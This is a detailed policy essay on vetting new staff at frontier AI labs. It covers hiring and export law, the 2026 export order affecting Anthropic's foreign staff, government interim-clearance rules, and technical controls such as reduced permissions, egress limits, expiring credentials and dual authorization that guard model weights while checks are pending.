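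Under California's Fair Chance Act, an employer with five or more staff may not ask about criminal history until it has made a conditional offer. If it then considers withdrawing the offer because of a conviction, it must weigh how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. It must also give written notice and allow at least five business days for a reply, with five more if the applicant disputes the record and needs time to gather evidence. A contested conviction can easily add three weeks. State regulations extend these protections to people who have already started work while the employer reviews their history, so a lab can't avoid the procedure by letting someone start early.

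Illinois has the best-known US law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to give written notice and get a signed release before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. This adds little delay, because an employer can make the release a condition of the job and people can sign it electronically. If a company fails to do this, each affected person can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. A lab with a Chicago office and fingerprint readers on its doors should get the releases signed before anyone's first day.

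The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars private employers from asking applicants to take a lie detector test, with a few exceptions for businesses such as guard companies and drug manufacturers. An employer can ask an existing employee to take one during an investigation into a specific loss, if it reasonably suspects her and she had access to what went missing. This might help a lab after a theft of model weights, but not with screening. The federal government can itself test some defense and intelligence contractors' staff, though whether those tests are good at finding spies is disputed.

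Collecting evidence about staff after they start work raises further legal questions. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether California and Illinois law allows labs to carry out the monitoring the draft calls for. It also asks what should count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens and for offices abroad.

A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report their vetting policies with each bid and recertify the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The requirement wouldn't give labs any new records to check.

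### Britain and the European Union

If the engineer were joining a London office, the lab would need to check her right to work before she started, because a later check wouldn't protect it from a penalty for illegal employment. For most private jobs in England and Wales, an employer can get only a basic criminal record certificate. It shows convictions that are still "unspent," meaning that not enough time has passed for the law to let people stop disclosing them. The government estimates that a basic check takes up to 14 days.

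Britain also publishes guidance for companies that do sensitive government work. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) has a separate standard for screening before formal vetting, alongside others for monitoring and continuing personnel security. That separation would suit labs too, because it gives the early checks a definite end point.

The EU is more restrictive about criminal records. Its General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process data on convictions only under official control or where EU or national law specifically allows it. What a lab may check therefore varies by country, and an applicant's consent alone isn't enough. People can also ask to see the data an employer holds about them, and the employer normally has a month to respond. A lab with offices in San Francisco, London and Paris will end up with quite different amounts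 of information about three people in the same role. It should set each person's early access by what it has verified about them.

### Citizenship and export rules

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally prohibits a lab from hiring only US citizens for its most sensitive jobs, even if the lab is worried about foreign spies. In hiring, employers may not discriminate by citizenship against citizens, most permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. Workers on temporary visas don't have this protection, but civil rights law still forbids rejecting them because of their national origin.

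A lab may restrict a post to citizens only when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab's own security policy doesn't qualify, nor does a voluntary standard such as the SL5 draft. But Walsh and colleagues explain that only citizens can get a US security clearance, so a lab whose government contract required clearances for certain posts could lawfully restrict those posts to citizens.

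Nationality still matters under export law. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the government treats that as a "deemed export" to the person's home country. The rules don't count citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons, so in practice they mostly affect staff on temporary visas.

A lab has to ask about nationality for export checks without letting the answer affect hiring. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had combined export checks with its right-to-work checks and demanded extra documents from permanent residents. It is safer to keep the two processes separate and ask the export questions only for jobs that involve controlled technology.

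If a job needs a license, the wait can be longer than for any of the background checks. Commerce Department rules require a decision within 90 days unless the case goes to the president, but time officials spend waiting for information doesn't count. Just Security notes that each application covers one person and that the employee must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. Compensating controls can make up for an unfinished reference check but not for a legally required license, so interim access isn't available here.

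Companies in other industries handle this with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. AI labs have an added difficulty because a model can produce controlled information on request, even if nobody has stored it in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log the prompts people give internal models and the models' outputs. Such logs would also help labs monitor anyone whose vetting is unfinished.

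In certain cases, US arms-export rules let a company share technical data with foreign employees if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. Nationality alone doesn't bar them. Contacts are a better basis for judging people than nationality, and a lab could use the Private SF-86 to ask everyone, including citizens, the same questions.

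### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The June 12, 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users covered the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Albergotti (2026) notes in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. Before the order, labs could reasonably assume that letting a colleague type questions into a model was not an export.

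Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed, and described it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Anthropic had to apply for an individual license before giving access to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. If Lutnick used the term as export rules define it, employees with permanent residence could have kept their access.

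Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the workaround narrow and said it did not justify withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users. If the workaround was the reason for the order, the order had little to do with whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted.

The order's legal basis was new and is open to challenge. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq, explains that Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with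 staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with some trusted partners and their foreign staff, but Mondaq notes that the exemption covered only Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns with the company. This ended the restrictions on the two models but left open whether the government could restrict another lab's next release in the same way.

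A lab can prepare by keeping an accurate record of which employees count as foreign persons and which systems each can reach. Indirect access makes this harder. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm note in The National Law Review, points out that people may use a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it. A lab that has mapped those routes can also use the map to keep newcomers out of models they aren't yet cleared for.

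### Whether to restrict foreign staff

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported on fears of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to Just Security's summary of that reporting, administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. The government has not published such a proposal, so its details are unknown.

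Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues for tighter control in Mint's *AI national security threat*. She says a spy doesn't need to steal a whole model, because just learning what a company is working on and with whom is valuable. The article also reports the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder and the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The limits of private vetting are a better argument for restriction. A foreign government can pressure an employee's parents back home, and a lab in San Francisco has almost no way to find out.

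But the labs depend heavily on the people a ban would exclude. Just Security cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China. *America is still beating China in the AI race*, in the newsletter Noahpinion, warns that driving Chinese researchers out could squander the American lead. They would take their knowledge with them, so a ban could give a rival some of the knowledge it was meant to protect.

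Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The arrested OpenAI engineer is a Saudi citizen, but Mint reports that he is a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so a ban that used the export rules' definition of a foreign person would not have applied to him. One unproven case can't settle the policy, but it shows how a ban could remove thousands of honest visa holders and still miss the person prosecutors are worried about.

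For most jobs, a ban would do far more harm than good. The case for one is stronger for the few people with custody of model weights, because a lab could fill those posts without most of its foreign researchers and could never undo a theft. Even there, the lab can get most of the benefit by basing the wait on how much of a person's history it can verify. An American who spent six years at a company in Shanghai would then wait as long as a Chinese colleague with the same work history. This rule would still fall hardest on immigrants, and a lab that adopted it should be ready to show in court that the job requires it.

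## Deciding whether to grant interim access

A lab may have clean results from the quick checks on a new engineer but still be waiting for her references and a reply from a former employer abroad. The lab then has to decide whether she can begin the sensitive part of her job. Governments have made such decisions under written rules for decades, and a lab could copy much of what they do.

### Interim clearance for US contractors

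The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Security Executive Agent Directive 8, *Temporary Eligibility*, in 2020 to replace a standard from the 1990s. The directive sets the policy for the whole US executive branch and covers five situations. An agency may give someone temporary access to classified information (usually called an interim clearance), temporary access at a higher level than they already have, or access on a single occasion. It may also let someone temporarily hold a sensitive position, or a more sensitive one than before.

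Under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal regulation for companies that do classified work, the company decides whether an employee's work requires classified information, but a government agency decides whether the employee is eligible to see it. The agency may grant temporary eligibility only if it has no adverse information that calls the person's eligibility into question. Companies can't request clearances just to keep a reserve of cleared staff.

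The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) routinely considers every contractor applicant for an interim clearance, according to its *Interim Clearances*, so a defense contractor doesn't have to make a special case for one. DCSA staff review the applicant's SF-86 questionnaire along with other files and systems, and they decide at about the time the investigation opens.

At that point they depend heavily on the applicant's own account. *Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants*, an older guide, urges applicants to answer fully and to use the remarks section to explain, for instance, that they had mental health treatment after a death or the end of a marriage. Without the explanation, an applicant might lose months of access over something an investigator could settle with one phone call. A private lab should likewise leave room on its form to explain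 a debt or a dismissal.

An interim Secret clearance doesn't give access to NATO information, material on secure communications, or Restricted Data (the legal term for certain information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials), even at the Secret level. Someone with an interim Top Secret clearance can see all three at that level, but only if they already have a final Secret clearance. The same approach would suit a lab employee who moves to a more sensitive job, since she could keep the access her completed check supports while the lab decides whether to grant the rest.

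The grant lasts no more than a year unless the agency approves a longer period. If the agency withdraws it, the employee can't appeal. Another agency may also decline to accept an interim clearance without further processing, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. A lab that hires from a competitor should be equally wary of relying on the competitor's unfinished vetting.

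Noncitizens can't get temporary eligibility. In rare cases, the government gives a noncitizen with unusual skills a limited authorization, which applies only to a specific contract and excludes Top Secret material.

### The Department of Energy's test of need

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, requires managers to justify each grant of interim access. Under its order *Personnel Security* (2022, revised October 2024), people can't request interim access for themselves. Their management must make the request, and the federal head of the office they are joining must approve it in writing.

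The request must also explain why an essential project would suffer serious delay or interference if the person had to wait, and why the department can't get a qualified person who already has the clearance. The second condition is harder to fake. Almost any manager can describe a delay as serious, but a manager who has to explain why none of the cleared staff could do the work may find that one of them can.

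The department's personnel security office then reviews the file. If it finds any information of security concern, it refuses the request and the case goes through normal processing. It doesn't weigh the concern against the urgency of the project, which is sensible, because reviewers would often put the urgency first.

For the lower clearance levels, the office needs a favorable review of the questionnaire, proof of citizenship and a clean FBI fingerprint check. For Top Secret and for Q, the department's highest access authorization, it also needs an FBI name check and a search of the National Crime Information Center, a police database. In every case, the department must already have requested the full investigation and asked for it to be expedited. This prevents a manager from getting someone interim access and then forgetting about the full investigation.

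The person receives written notice that the access depends on the investigation and that the department may cancel it whenever a concern arises. Nobody can appeal a cancellation, but the department still finishes the investigation and decides on the final clearance.

Employees who already have a clearance can get access one level higher for up to 180 days, for a need the department doesn't expect to recur. The request must name the information they will see. A fully cleared person supervises them and keeps general custody of the material. Before agreeing, the security office must check that the request isn't being used to avoid the normal process.

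The department can grant an outside expert access to specific information on a single occasion, but it normally keeps such people off classified computer systems. USALearning, a government training site, describes a similar scheme for government staff who need access one level above their own for a short project, a course or a visit. After using it, they must wait 365 days before getting it again. A lab could similarly show a visiting specialist only the charts she needs on a colleague's screen, without creating an account for her.

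For many labs, the most useful option is to let new staff start work without sensitive access while their vetting is pending. When the department urgently needs to fill a sensitive position, it can hire someone before the investigation ends, but managers must keep the new employee away from classified information and from the duties that make the position sensitive. The employee is paid and can learn the building, the tools and the routine work. A lab could do this for nearly anyone, and it avoids most of the risk.

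### Short-term and provisional access in Australia

Australia distinguishes between people who need classified material briefly and people who are waiting for a clearance. Short-term access is for the first group. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy amendment* clarifies that a person can have this access for a total of three months in any 12-month period, however many government bodies are involved. Without that clarification, someone could have had three months of access at one agency and then three more at another.

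Provisional access is for people whose clearance applications are in progress, and it lasts until the process ends. The agency assesses the risk of each grant, carries out ordinary employment screening and supervises the access. Temporary access to Top Secret material generally requires an existing lower-level clearance.

A fixed time limit on interim access works when the job is short. For a permanent employee, it makes more sense for access to last until the vetting decision, but if the vetting stalls, she could stay on interim access for a very long time. A lab should use both limits and end access at whichever comes first.

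| Rule | What must be clear first | Who approves | What stays off limits | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contractors, Part 117 | Questionnaire, citizenship and other government files, with no adverse information | A government agency | At interim Secret: Restricted Data, NATO and secure communications material | One year unless the agency approves more | None against withdrawal |
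| Energy, interim clearance | Questionnaire, citizenship and fingerprints; two more FBI checks for Top Secret and Q | The head of the person's office, then the security office | Special programs, codes and nuclear weapon data, unless the office in charge agrees | Until the investigation ends or a concern arises | None against cancellation |
| Energy, one level higher | A current clearance and no known concern | The security office | Everything except the information named in the request | 180 days | None |
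| Australia, short-term | Employment screening and a risk assessment | The employing agency | Top Secret, for people with no lower clearance | Three months in any 12 | At the agency's discretion |
| Australia, provisional | The same, with a clearance application in progress | The employing agency | Top Secret, for people with no lower clearance | Until the vetting ends | At the agency's discretion |

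Under all of these rules, a person who is denied interim access has little or no recourse. That is harsh, but interim access benefits the organization more than the employee, who still gets a full decision later.

### Waiting times and grant rates

ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?* estimates that an interim clearance takes 5 to 10 days after the government receives a properly completed questionnaire. This is a job site's estimate, not an official statistic. In the mid-2020s, full vetting generally took several months for a Secret clearance and often more than half a year for Top Secret.

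DCSA's page on interim clearances doesn't give the share of applicants who get one, so a lab can't use it to judge how strict the "no adverse information" standard is in practice. If DCSA approves nearly everyone, the standard mainly filters out obvious problems, but if it turns away a third, many people who later pass the full check must first wait months. A lab that starts granting interim access should record its approval rate from the first case, along with how many of the people it approves later fail the full check.

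Most labs have less to gain from interim access than the government does, because their vetting takes less time. An interim clearance can save a defense contractor six months of an engineer's time. Interim access might save a lab only a week or two for a new hire who has always lived in the United States, or nothing if the lab sent out the vetting paperwork with the job offer.

Interim access saves a lab much more time when the new hire has lived in several countries, because vetting then takes longer. But the unfinished checks are often the ones that bear on foreign recruitment. Interim access therefore saves the most time when the lab knows least about the person, so the lab shouldn't treat a long wait as an argument for granting it.

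### Nuclear plants after September 11

US nuclear power plants once had a formal system of temporary access and then cut it back. A worker with "unescorted access" can move around a plant's protected areas alone. Industry guidelines from around 1990, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps on file, describe a full check of employment, education, criminal history, credit and character, plus a psychological evaluation. They also have a section on temporary unescorted access.

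In a 1991 guide, the NRC explained that this temporary access could last up to 180 uninterrupted days. Longer access did not count as temporary, and issuing back-to-back temporary authorizations would be a misuse of the provision. Under the old text of the rule, which Chan Robles reproduces, existing staff who had already had unescorted access for at least 180 days when the rule took effect that April needed no further evaluation, although supervisors still had to watch for worrying behavior.

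The NRC reconsidered after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It issued security advisories to the plants and made some binding in February 2002. On January 7, 2003, it ordered all 103 operating plants to tighten their access programs. In a press release the next day, the NRC (2003) said the measures generally included restricting temporary unescorted access. Plants also had to re-verify the background investigations of people who already had access.

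The release connects the order to the attacks and to the security review that followed. It doesn't mention anyone misusing temporary access. The NRC had become worried about a different kind of attacker, and that changed how much risk it would accept from someone a plant had only partly checked. A lab that decides to defend against a top-priority state operation is making a similar change and should review its interim access rules at the same time.

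The public evidence doesn't establish that the NRC abolished interim access. The release uses the word "restricting," and NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the rule that later incorporated much of the post-2001 regime, notes that the specifics of the earlier orders remain protected. The current regulation in the eCFR requires a background investigation before a plant grants unescorted access, which leaves much less room for the old practice. But a 2023 NRC manual still refers to "interim" unescorted access for the commission's own contract inspectors.

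Two other parts of the order are worth copying. Plants had to share important background investigations with one another, which matters because many workers travel between plants for maintenance. AI labs also often hire from each other, though a lab would need the applicant's consent and good legal advice before passing on a file. Plants could also object in writing within 20 days if a measure would make their operation less safe. Labs need a similar procedure, because keeping a new security engineer away from the systems she was hired to fix could leave those systems exposed for longer.

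Plants could still let unvetted workers in with an escort, so restricting unescorted access didn't mean sending people home. Labs can do the same in a secure room, but supervising someone's access to a codebase is much harder.

### Where the comparison with government fails

A lab can copy the forms and time limits of these systems much more easily than it can get the evidence they rely on. A lab and the Department of Energy might both call a file "clear," but the department has ruled out much more because it has FBI results.

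The lab can partly make up for this by doing some slower checks earlier. For sensitive roles, it should hold the subject interview and speak to at least one former colleague before it grants interim access. That may delay the decision by a week, which is reasonable.

The law also gives the government more ways to deter misconduct than it gives AI labs. People can be prosecuted for lying on the SF-86 or for mishandling classified material, even if they don't pass it to anyone. A lab employee who steals trade secrets can go to prison too. But if she tells a friend about an unpublished training method or takes notes home against the rules, the lab can usually do little beyond firing or suing her. The lab should therefore rely less on promises and more on limiting what she can access.

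Another protection for defense contractors is that the company that wants the employee doesn't decide whether she is eligible. A lab makes that decision itself, even though the delay hurts its own work. Moving the decision from the hiring manager to the security team helps, but both still report to executives who want the model to ship. Labs can't fully solve this conflict of interest on their own, which is one of the better arguments for the government partnership that the SL5 Task Force is considering.

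Refusing interim access without an appeal is easier to defend in government, where the full vetting that follows has its own review procedures. A lab employee may have no such review. If a lab wants to allow no appeal against interim refusals, it should at least promise to finish vetting the employee and to have any final refusal reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in the earlier decision.

A lab also shouldn't copy the rule against temporary access for noncitizens, because the legal and practical reasons against hiring only citizens apply here too.

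### A decision procedure for a lab

The procedure proposed below borrows most from the Department of Energy. No lab or standards body has published one like it, so a lab would need to adjust it after its first few dozen cases.

The lab should first decide whether early access is needed. For ordinary jobs, at SenL-1 and SenL-2, it can consider everyone automatically, as DCSA does, because little can go wrong and written requests would waste time. From SenL-3 up, the manager should have to explain in writing which work would stop, why no cleared colleague can do it, and why the newcomer can't spend her first weeks on something less sensitive. Many requests should fail at this step.

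The security team then looks at the fast checks. It should have confirmed the person's identity, searched court records in the places she has lived, checked the sanctions lists and read her disclosure form. For SenL-3 and SenL-4, it also needs the interview and one reference. A check whose result hasn't arrived doesn't count as clear. If the team finds something worrying, it refuses interim access but continues the full check, and it doesn't hold the refusal against her later.

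The next factor is the role, which determines what the person could steal. Suppose that keeping an engineer off a project for two months costs a lab $200,000, and that the theft of the project's model weights would cost it $2 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that she would steal the weights in those two months and that the missing checks would have revealed her in time. If she could steal only product code worth $2 million, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 10. These numbers are made up, but the ratio between them is plausible.

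A lab can't tell by looking at a job applicant whether the chance that they pose a threat is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. For its most valuable assets, it therefore can't show that early access is worth the risk, however good the candidate seems. This is the best argument for banning interim access outright at SenL-5, although the SL5 draft would allow it with compensating controls. At SenL-4, the lab should allow interim access only where the person can do useful work without accessing raw weights, changing permissions or editing logs.

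If controls would stop nine out of ten attempted thefts, the 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. The controls must work on the day access begins, so the security team should test them beforehand by logging in with the newcomer's account and trying to open something she shouldn't see. If the lab still plans to add monitoring, she should wait for access until it is in place.

The hiring manager may request interim access but shouldn't approve it. At SenL-3, the head of security or a deputy can approve it. At SenL-4, an executive outside the project should also sign, preferably one whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. Both should record their reasons in a few sentences. If the grant goes wrong, investigators will want to know what the lab knew at the time, and people tend to decide more carefully when they have to write down their reasons.

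Every grant of interim access needs an end date. Most of a lab's checks take weeks, so a year would be far too long, and sixty days seems a sensible maximum. Access should end earlier if the check finishes, a concern arises or the need disappears. The lab should program the date into its access system so that the account closes automatically, because some accounts will stay open if managers have to remember to close them.

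### Two hires

In the first case, the engineer's team has found a fault in the training of its unreleased model, and the two cleared people who understand that part of the software are already working on it full time. Her manager has shown that the need is real. Her identity, court records and disclosure form are clear. The security team has interviewed her and spoken to a former colleague. The lab is still waiting to hear from two more references and a company in Toronto where she worked for three years.

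Her original job description included handling the weight files, and the lab should refuse interim access on those terms. But her manager agrees that she can do nearly all of the debugging through an interface that runs experiments and returns results. That lowers the role to about SenL-3. The security team confirms that her account can't open the weight files or other research teams' documents. The head of security grants access for 60 days, and she starts on Monday. If Toronto hasn't replied by the end of the 60 days, her access stops unless someone makes a new decision.

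The second hire, a cluster administrator with 15 years of experience, looks on paper like a lower risk than the engineer. His fast checks found no problems, he has never lived abroad, and three former colleagues speak warmly of him. He is also needed now, because one administrator has just resigned and another is on parental leave.

The lab should still refuse. His job would let him change other people's permissions and shut down the monitoring the lab would rely on to watch him. The lab could take away those powers, but then he couldn't do the work it urgently needs. It could have a cleared administrator approve each of his commands, but the remaining administrators are already overstretched, and one who has to approve 200 commands a day will soon stop reading them.

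The administrator whose check is pending starts on a test cluster that holds no protected data, where he can learn the lab's tools and repair machines. The other administrators work overtime for three weeks while the security team finishes his check. His manager will probably complain that the lab trusted a less experienced person sooner, and may well be right that he is more trustworthy than that person. But the lab doesn't know that yet, and if it gave him access and was wrong about him, he could delete the evidence.

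## Controls that reduce the risk until vetting is complete

The engineer starts on Monday with up to 60 days of interim access, while the lab waits to hear from two references and her old employer in Toronto. Until they reply, the lab relies on safeguards around her work to partly replace the missing checks. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of safeguards to *The Sensitivity Levels Framework (SenLs)*, dated November 2025, and the SL5 Task Force still relied on it in the June 2026 revision. No public copy seems easy to find, so a lab working from the draft has to write its own list. It also needs a way to tell whether a safeguard makes up for any of the missing vetting.

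### When a control counts as compensating

NIST expects a compensating control to give protection equivalent or comparable to that of the control it replaces. It also expects the organization to explain why it can't use the ordinary control and to accept the remaining risk. Here the explanation is easy, since vetting isn't finished. But "comparable" is vague, and a manager in a hurry could interpret it too loosely.

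The payment card industry has a stricter test for substitute controls. The PCI Data Security Standard, which companies that handle card data follow, allows a substitute when a company has a legitimate, documented reason for not meeting a requirement. The substitute must have the same intent and rigor as the original requirement and provide a similar level of defense. It must also go "above and beyond" what the standard already demands, so a company can't make up for skipping one requirement by meeting another that already applied to it.

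Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people away from sensitive assets. Technical controls can't uncover what vetting might, such as an engineer's cousin in a foreign ministry, but they can make it matter less whether she is trustworthy. If she can't reach the model weights, she can't steal them, even if vetting would have raised concerns about her. Controls that remove an ability therefore come much closer to serving the purpose of vetting than controls that only record what she does.

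The "above and beyond" condition is hardest to meet at a lab with good security. If a lab already applies the Frontier Model Forum's recommended practices to everyone, it can't also count them as compensation for a newcomer's unfinished check. The same problem arises under the SL5 draft, which requires even a fully vetted SenL-4 researcher to have an escort in a Red Zone and a second approval for sensitive operations on protected models. Those two rules alone therefore can't compensate for an unvetted colleague's unfinished check.

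Companies that use substitute controls for card data must also justify them again at every annual assessment, often to an outside assessor. A lab would be judging its own substitute controls, so for each one it should at least write down what the newcomer can't do that a vetted colleague in the same job can.

For organizations that have to use hardware or software they can neither trust nor replace, NIST suggests enhanced auditing, restrictions on access to source code and system utilities, and protection against file deletion. These measures would also be a suitable starting point for an engineer whose reference checks aren't finished.

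### Withheld and reduced permissions

The simplest control is to withhold permissions from the newcomer, which protects against sabotage as well as theft. Most large organizations attach permissions to roles, so a lab can create a reduced copy of each sensitive role for people whose vetting is pending. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a catalog of measures for AI systems, recommends using roles to restrict who can start or change a training run. The engineer's reduced role would let her submit experiments on the unreleased model and read the results, but not start a training run, edit the training data or change anyone's permissions.

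RAND also recommends restricting sensitive data by clearance level. This requires the access system to check each person's vetting status, which the security or personnel team usually keeps in a separate database. If a lab doesn't connect the two, it depends on somebody remembering to assign the reduced-access role to anyone whose vetting is pending, and somebody will eventually assign the normal role by mistake.

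Unlike the other controls, withholding a permission works even if nobody is paying attention, but people can often get the information indirectly. A colleague may paste part of a restricted document into a chat channel or share a folder as a favor. Internal AI assistants are a bigger problem, because if the lab's assistant can read every document in the company, the engineer can ask it about files she can't open herself. The assistant should therefore run with the permissions of whoever is asking, and the security team should include it when testing her account before she starts.

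The permissions the engineer keeps also carry some risk. The experiment interface lets her keep collecting outputs from a model that nobody outside the lab has seen, and an attacker could use them to train an imitation. A daily cap on her queries would limit how many she could collect. The lab could set it at about twice what her vetted teammates use in a normal week of debugging and raise it when she has a reason.

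Permissions do much less to protect research insights. The second of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five levels limits sensitive research to people who need it and bans sending it through personal email or unmanaged messaging apps. Both measures help, but permissions can't stop someone from overhearing a conversation at lunch. To prevent that, a lab has to rely on seating, meeting lists, and colleagues who know which topics to avoid around someone whose vetting is pending.

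### A separate place to work

Reduced permissions still leave newcomers on the same systems as everyone else, where one badly configured folder can expose material they shouldn't see. A separate environment lets them work with no connection to the most sensitive material. Outside the Weight Enclaves, the network in the SL5 draft includes confined environments, which are physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. These are mainly for experiments that AI models write and run themselves, since nobody has fully reviewed that code. A lab could also use them for code written by staff whose vetting is pending.

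The newcomer's environment might hold her team's software tools, a small sample of training data and an older model. An openly released model would be safer, because anything she could steal from it is already public. If her code is faulty or malicious, the damage stays inside the environment. The lab can also erase it and start again, which it couldn't do with its main research systems.

The separate environment works well for learning the tools but badly for some of the real work. The fault the engineer's team found is in the training of the unreleased model and may not appear in a smaller one, since many training problems show up only at full scale. She can spend her first week or two in the separate environment, but after that she will probably have to use the experiment interface, and the other controls will have to protect the model.

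The greater danger is the code that leaves the enclave, because when colleagues merge a newcomer's code into the main training software, it runs with their permissions rather than the newcomer's. The draft already calls for testing and signing enclave code. For a person on interim access, the lab should also require a line-by-line review by a fully vetted engineer who knows that part of the software.

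Review catches honest mistakes far more reliably than disguised backdoors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2024 compromise of XZ Utils, an open-source compression library that many Linux systems use. The attacker contributed useful code for about two years and became a maintainer before adding a backdoor. Another developer found it largely by luck, after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. No interim period would have been long enough to expose that attacker. The case supports reviewing everyone's code, and newcomers' code most closely.

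### Limits on outbound data

Because weights are large files, a lab can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold them, so that copying them takes long enough for somebody to notice. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, it described such limits, which it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", as one of more than 100 security controls. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit at the boundary of each Weight Enclave that holds even if an attacker has taken over the software inside. Anything too big for the limit would have to leave on encrypted physical media.

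A cap on outbound traffic can prevent someone with interim access from copying out all of a model's weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under six hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. To prevent a full copy from leaving during 60 days of interim access, the lab would have to hold total outbound traffic below about 390 kilobytes a second. That is slow for moving files, but it still allows tens of thousands of words of text every second, so researchers could get most of their results out.

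A thief could also shrink the file first. Storing a model's numbers less precisely can cut the file to a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality, which lowers the safe limit to below 100 kilobytes a second. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists it as an open question that depends on the model's size and the attacker.

A limit on the whole enclave applies equally to every user, so it doesn't compensate for one person's incomplete vetting. The lab can do that by giving the newcomer's account its own limit on the results she takes out. A limit of 50 megabytes a day would let her remove at most three gigabytes in 60 days, or about 0.15 percent of the weights. Most vetted researchers would find that limit irritating, but someone debugging through an interface might never reach it.

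Physical media can bypass the outbound limit, so a newcomer shouldn't carry them, prepare them or approve a transfer. The limit also does almost nothing to protect research insights, because a page of notes on a new training method is a few kilobytes and would pass through in a fraction of a second.

Anthropic's published measures are good evidence that a lab can run these controls alongside its research, but weaker evidence that the controls would stop spies. According to the company's ASL-3 report, the security measures protect weights against non-state attackers. In the month the report came out, Anthropic also changed its policy so that the ASL-3 standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The standard would therefore not cover a new hire working for a foreign intelligence service, who would be both a state-backed attacker and a sophisticated insider.

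### Credentials that expire

Many systems issue passwords or digital keys that work until somebody cancels them. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to avoid such static or persistent credentials. A lab can instead issue credentials that last a few hours and renew them only while the person is still entitled to them. OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a related arrangement, in which access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period unless renewed.

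The lab could issue the engineer an eight-hour credential each morning. The system would first check that her interim grant was still in force and that nobody had raised a concern. If a worrying reference came in on Tuesday afternoon, the security team could cancel her session at once, and the system wouldn't issue a new credential on Wednesday even if the team had missed one of her accounts. A short-lived credential is also less useful to an outsider who steals it.

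Access that expires after eight hours doesn't limit what an engineer can do during those hours. It also fails if she can create something that outlasts it. An engineer can often generate a key for a program, schedule a nightly job, or set up an account for an automated agent, and any of these may keep working after her own access ends. A person on interim access shouldn't be able to create them. If her work needs an automated job, a vetted colleague can own it.

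Security teams tend to underestimate how much expiring credentials disrupt work. A three-day experiment shouldn't fail because the newcomer who started it went home and her credentials expired. If it does, engineers will work around the rule, and a colleague with longer access may lend her his account. The lab should let a running experiment finish under its own narrow permission but require her to log in again to see the results.

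### Dual authorization and the second approver

Anthropic's ASL-3 controls include dual authorization for access to model weights, which Anthropic calls "two-party authorization." Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that each person holds a part that is useless alone. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. They consider the rule particularly important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated attackers.

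The draft doesn't specify whether the other approver must have finished vetting. It uses NIST's wording, "two authorized individuals," and a person with a valid interim grant is arguably authorized. Read literally, the draft would let a newcomer and a custodian together approve an export of weights. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether it would allow that.

Staff whose vetting is pending shouldn't give the second approval for anything that touches weights, keys, permissions or logs. Operators of the internet's domain name system similarly guard a master signing key that several people must handle together. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy v3.7* warns that neglecting personnel security jeopardizes two-person integrity and dual control. A second approval is valuable because the second person might refuse, and the lab has to be able to trust that refusal.

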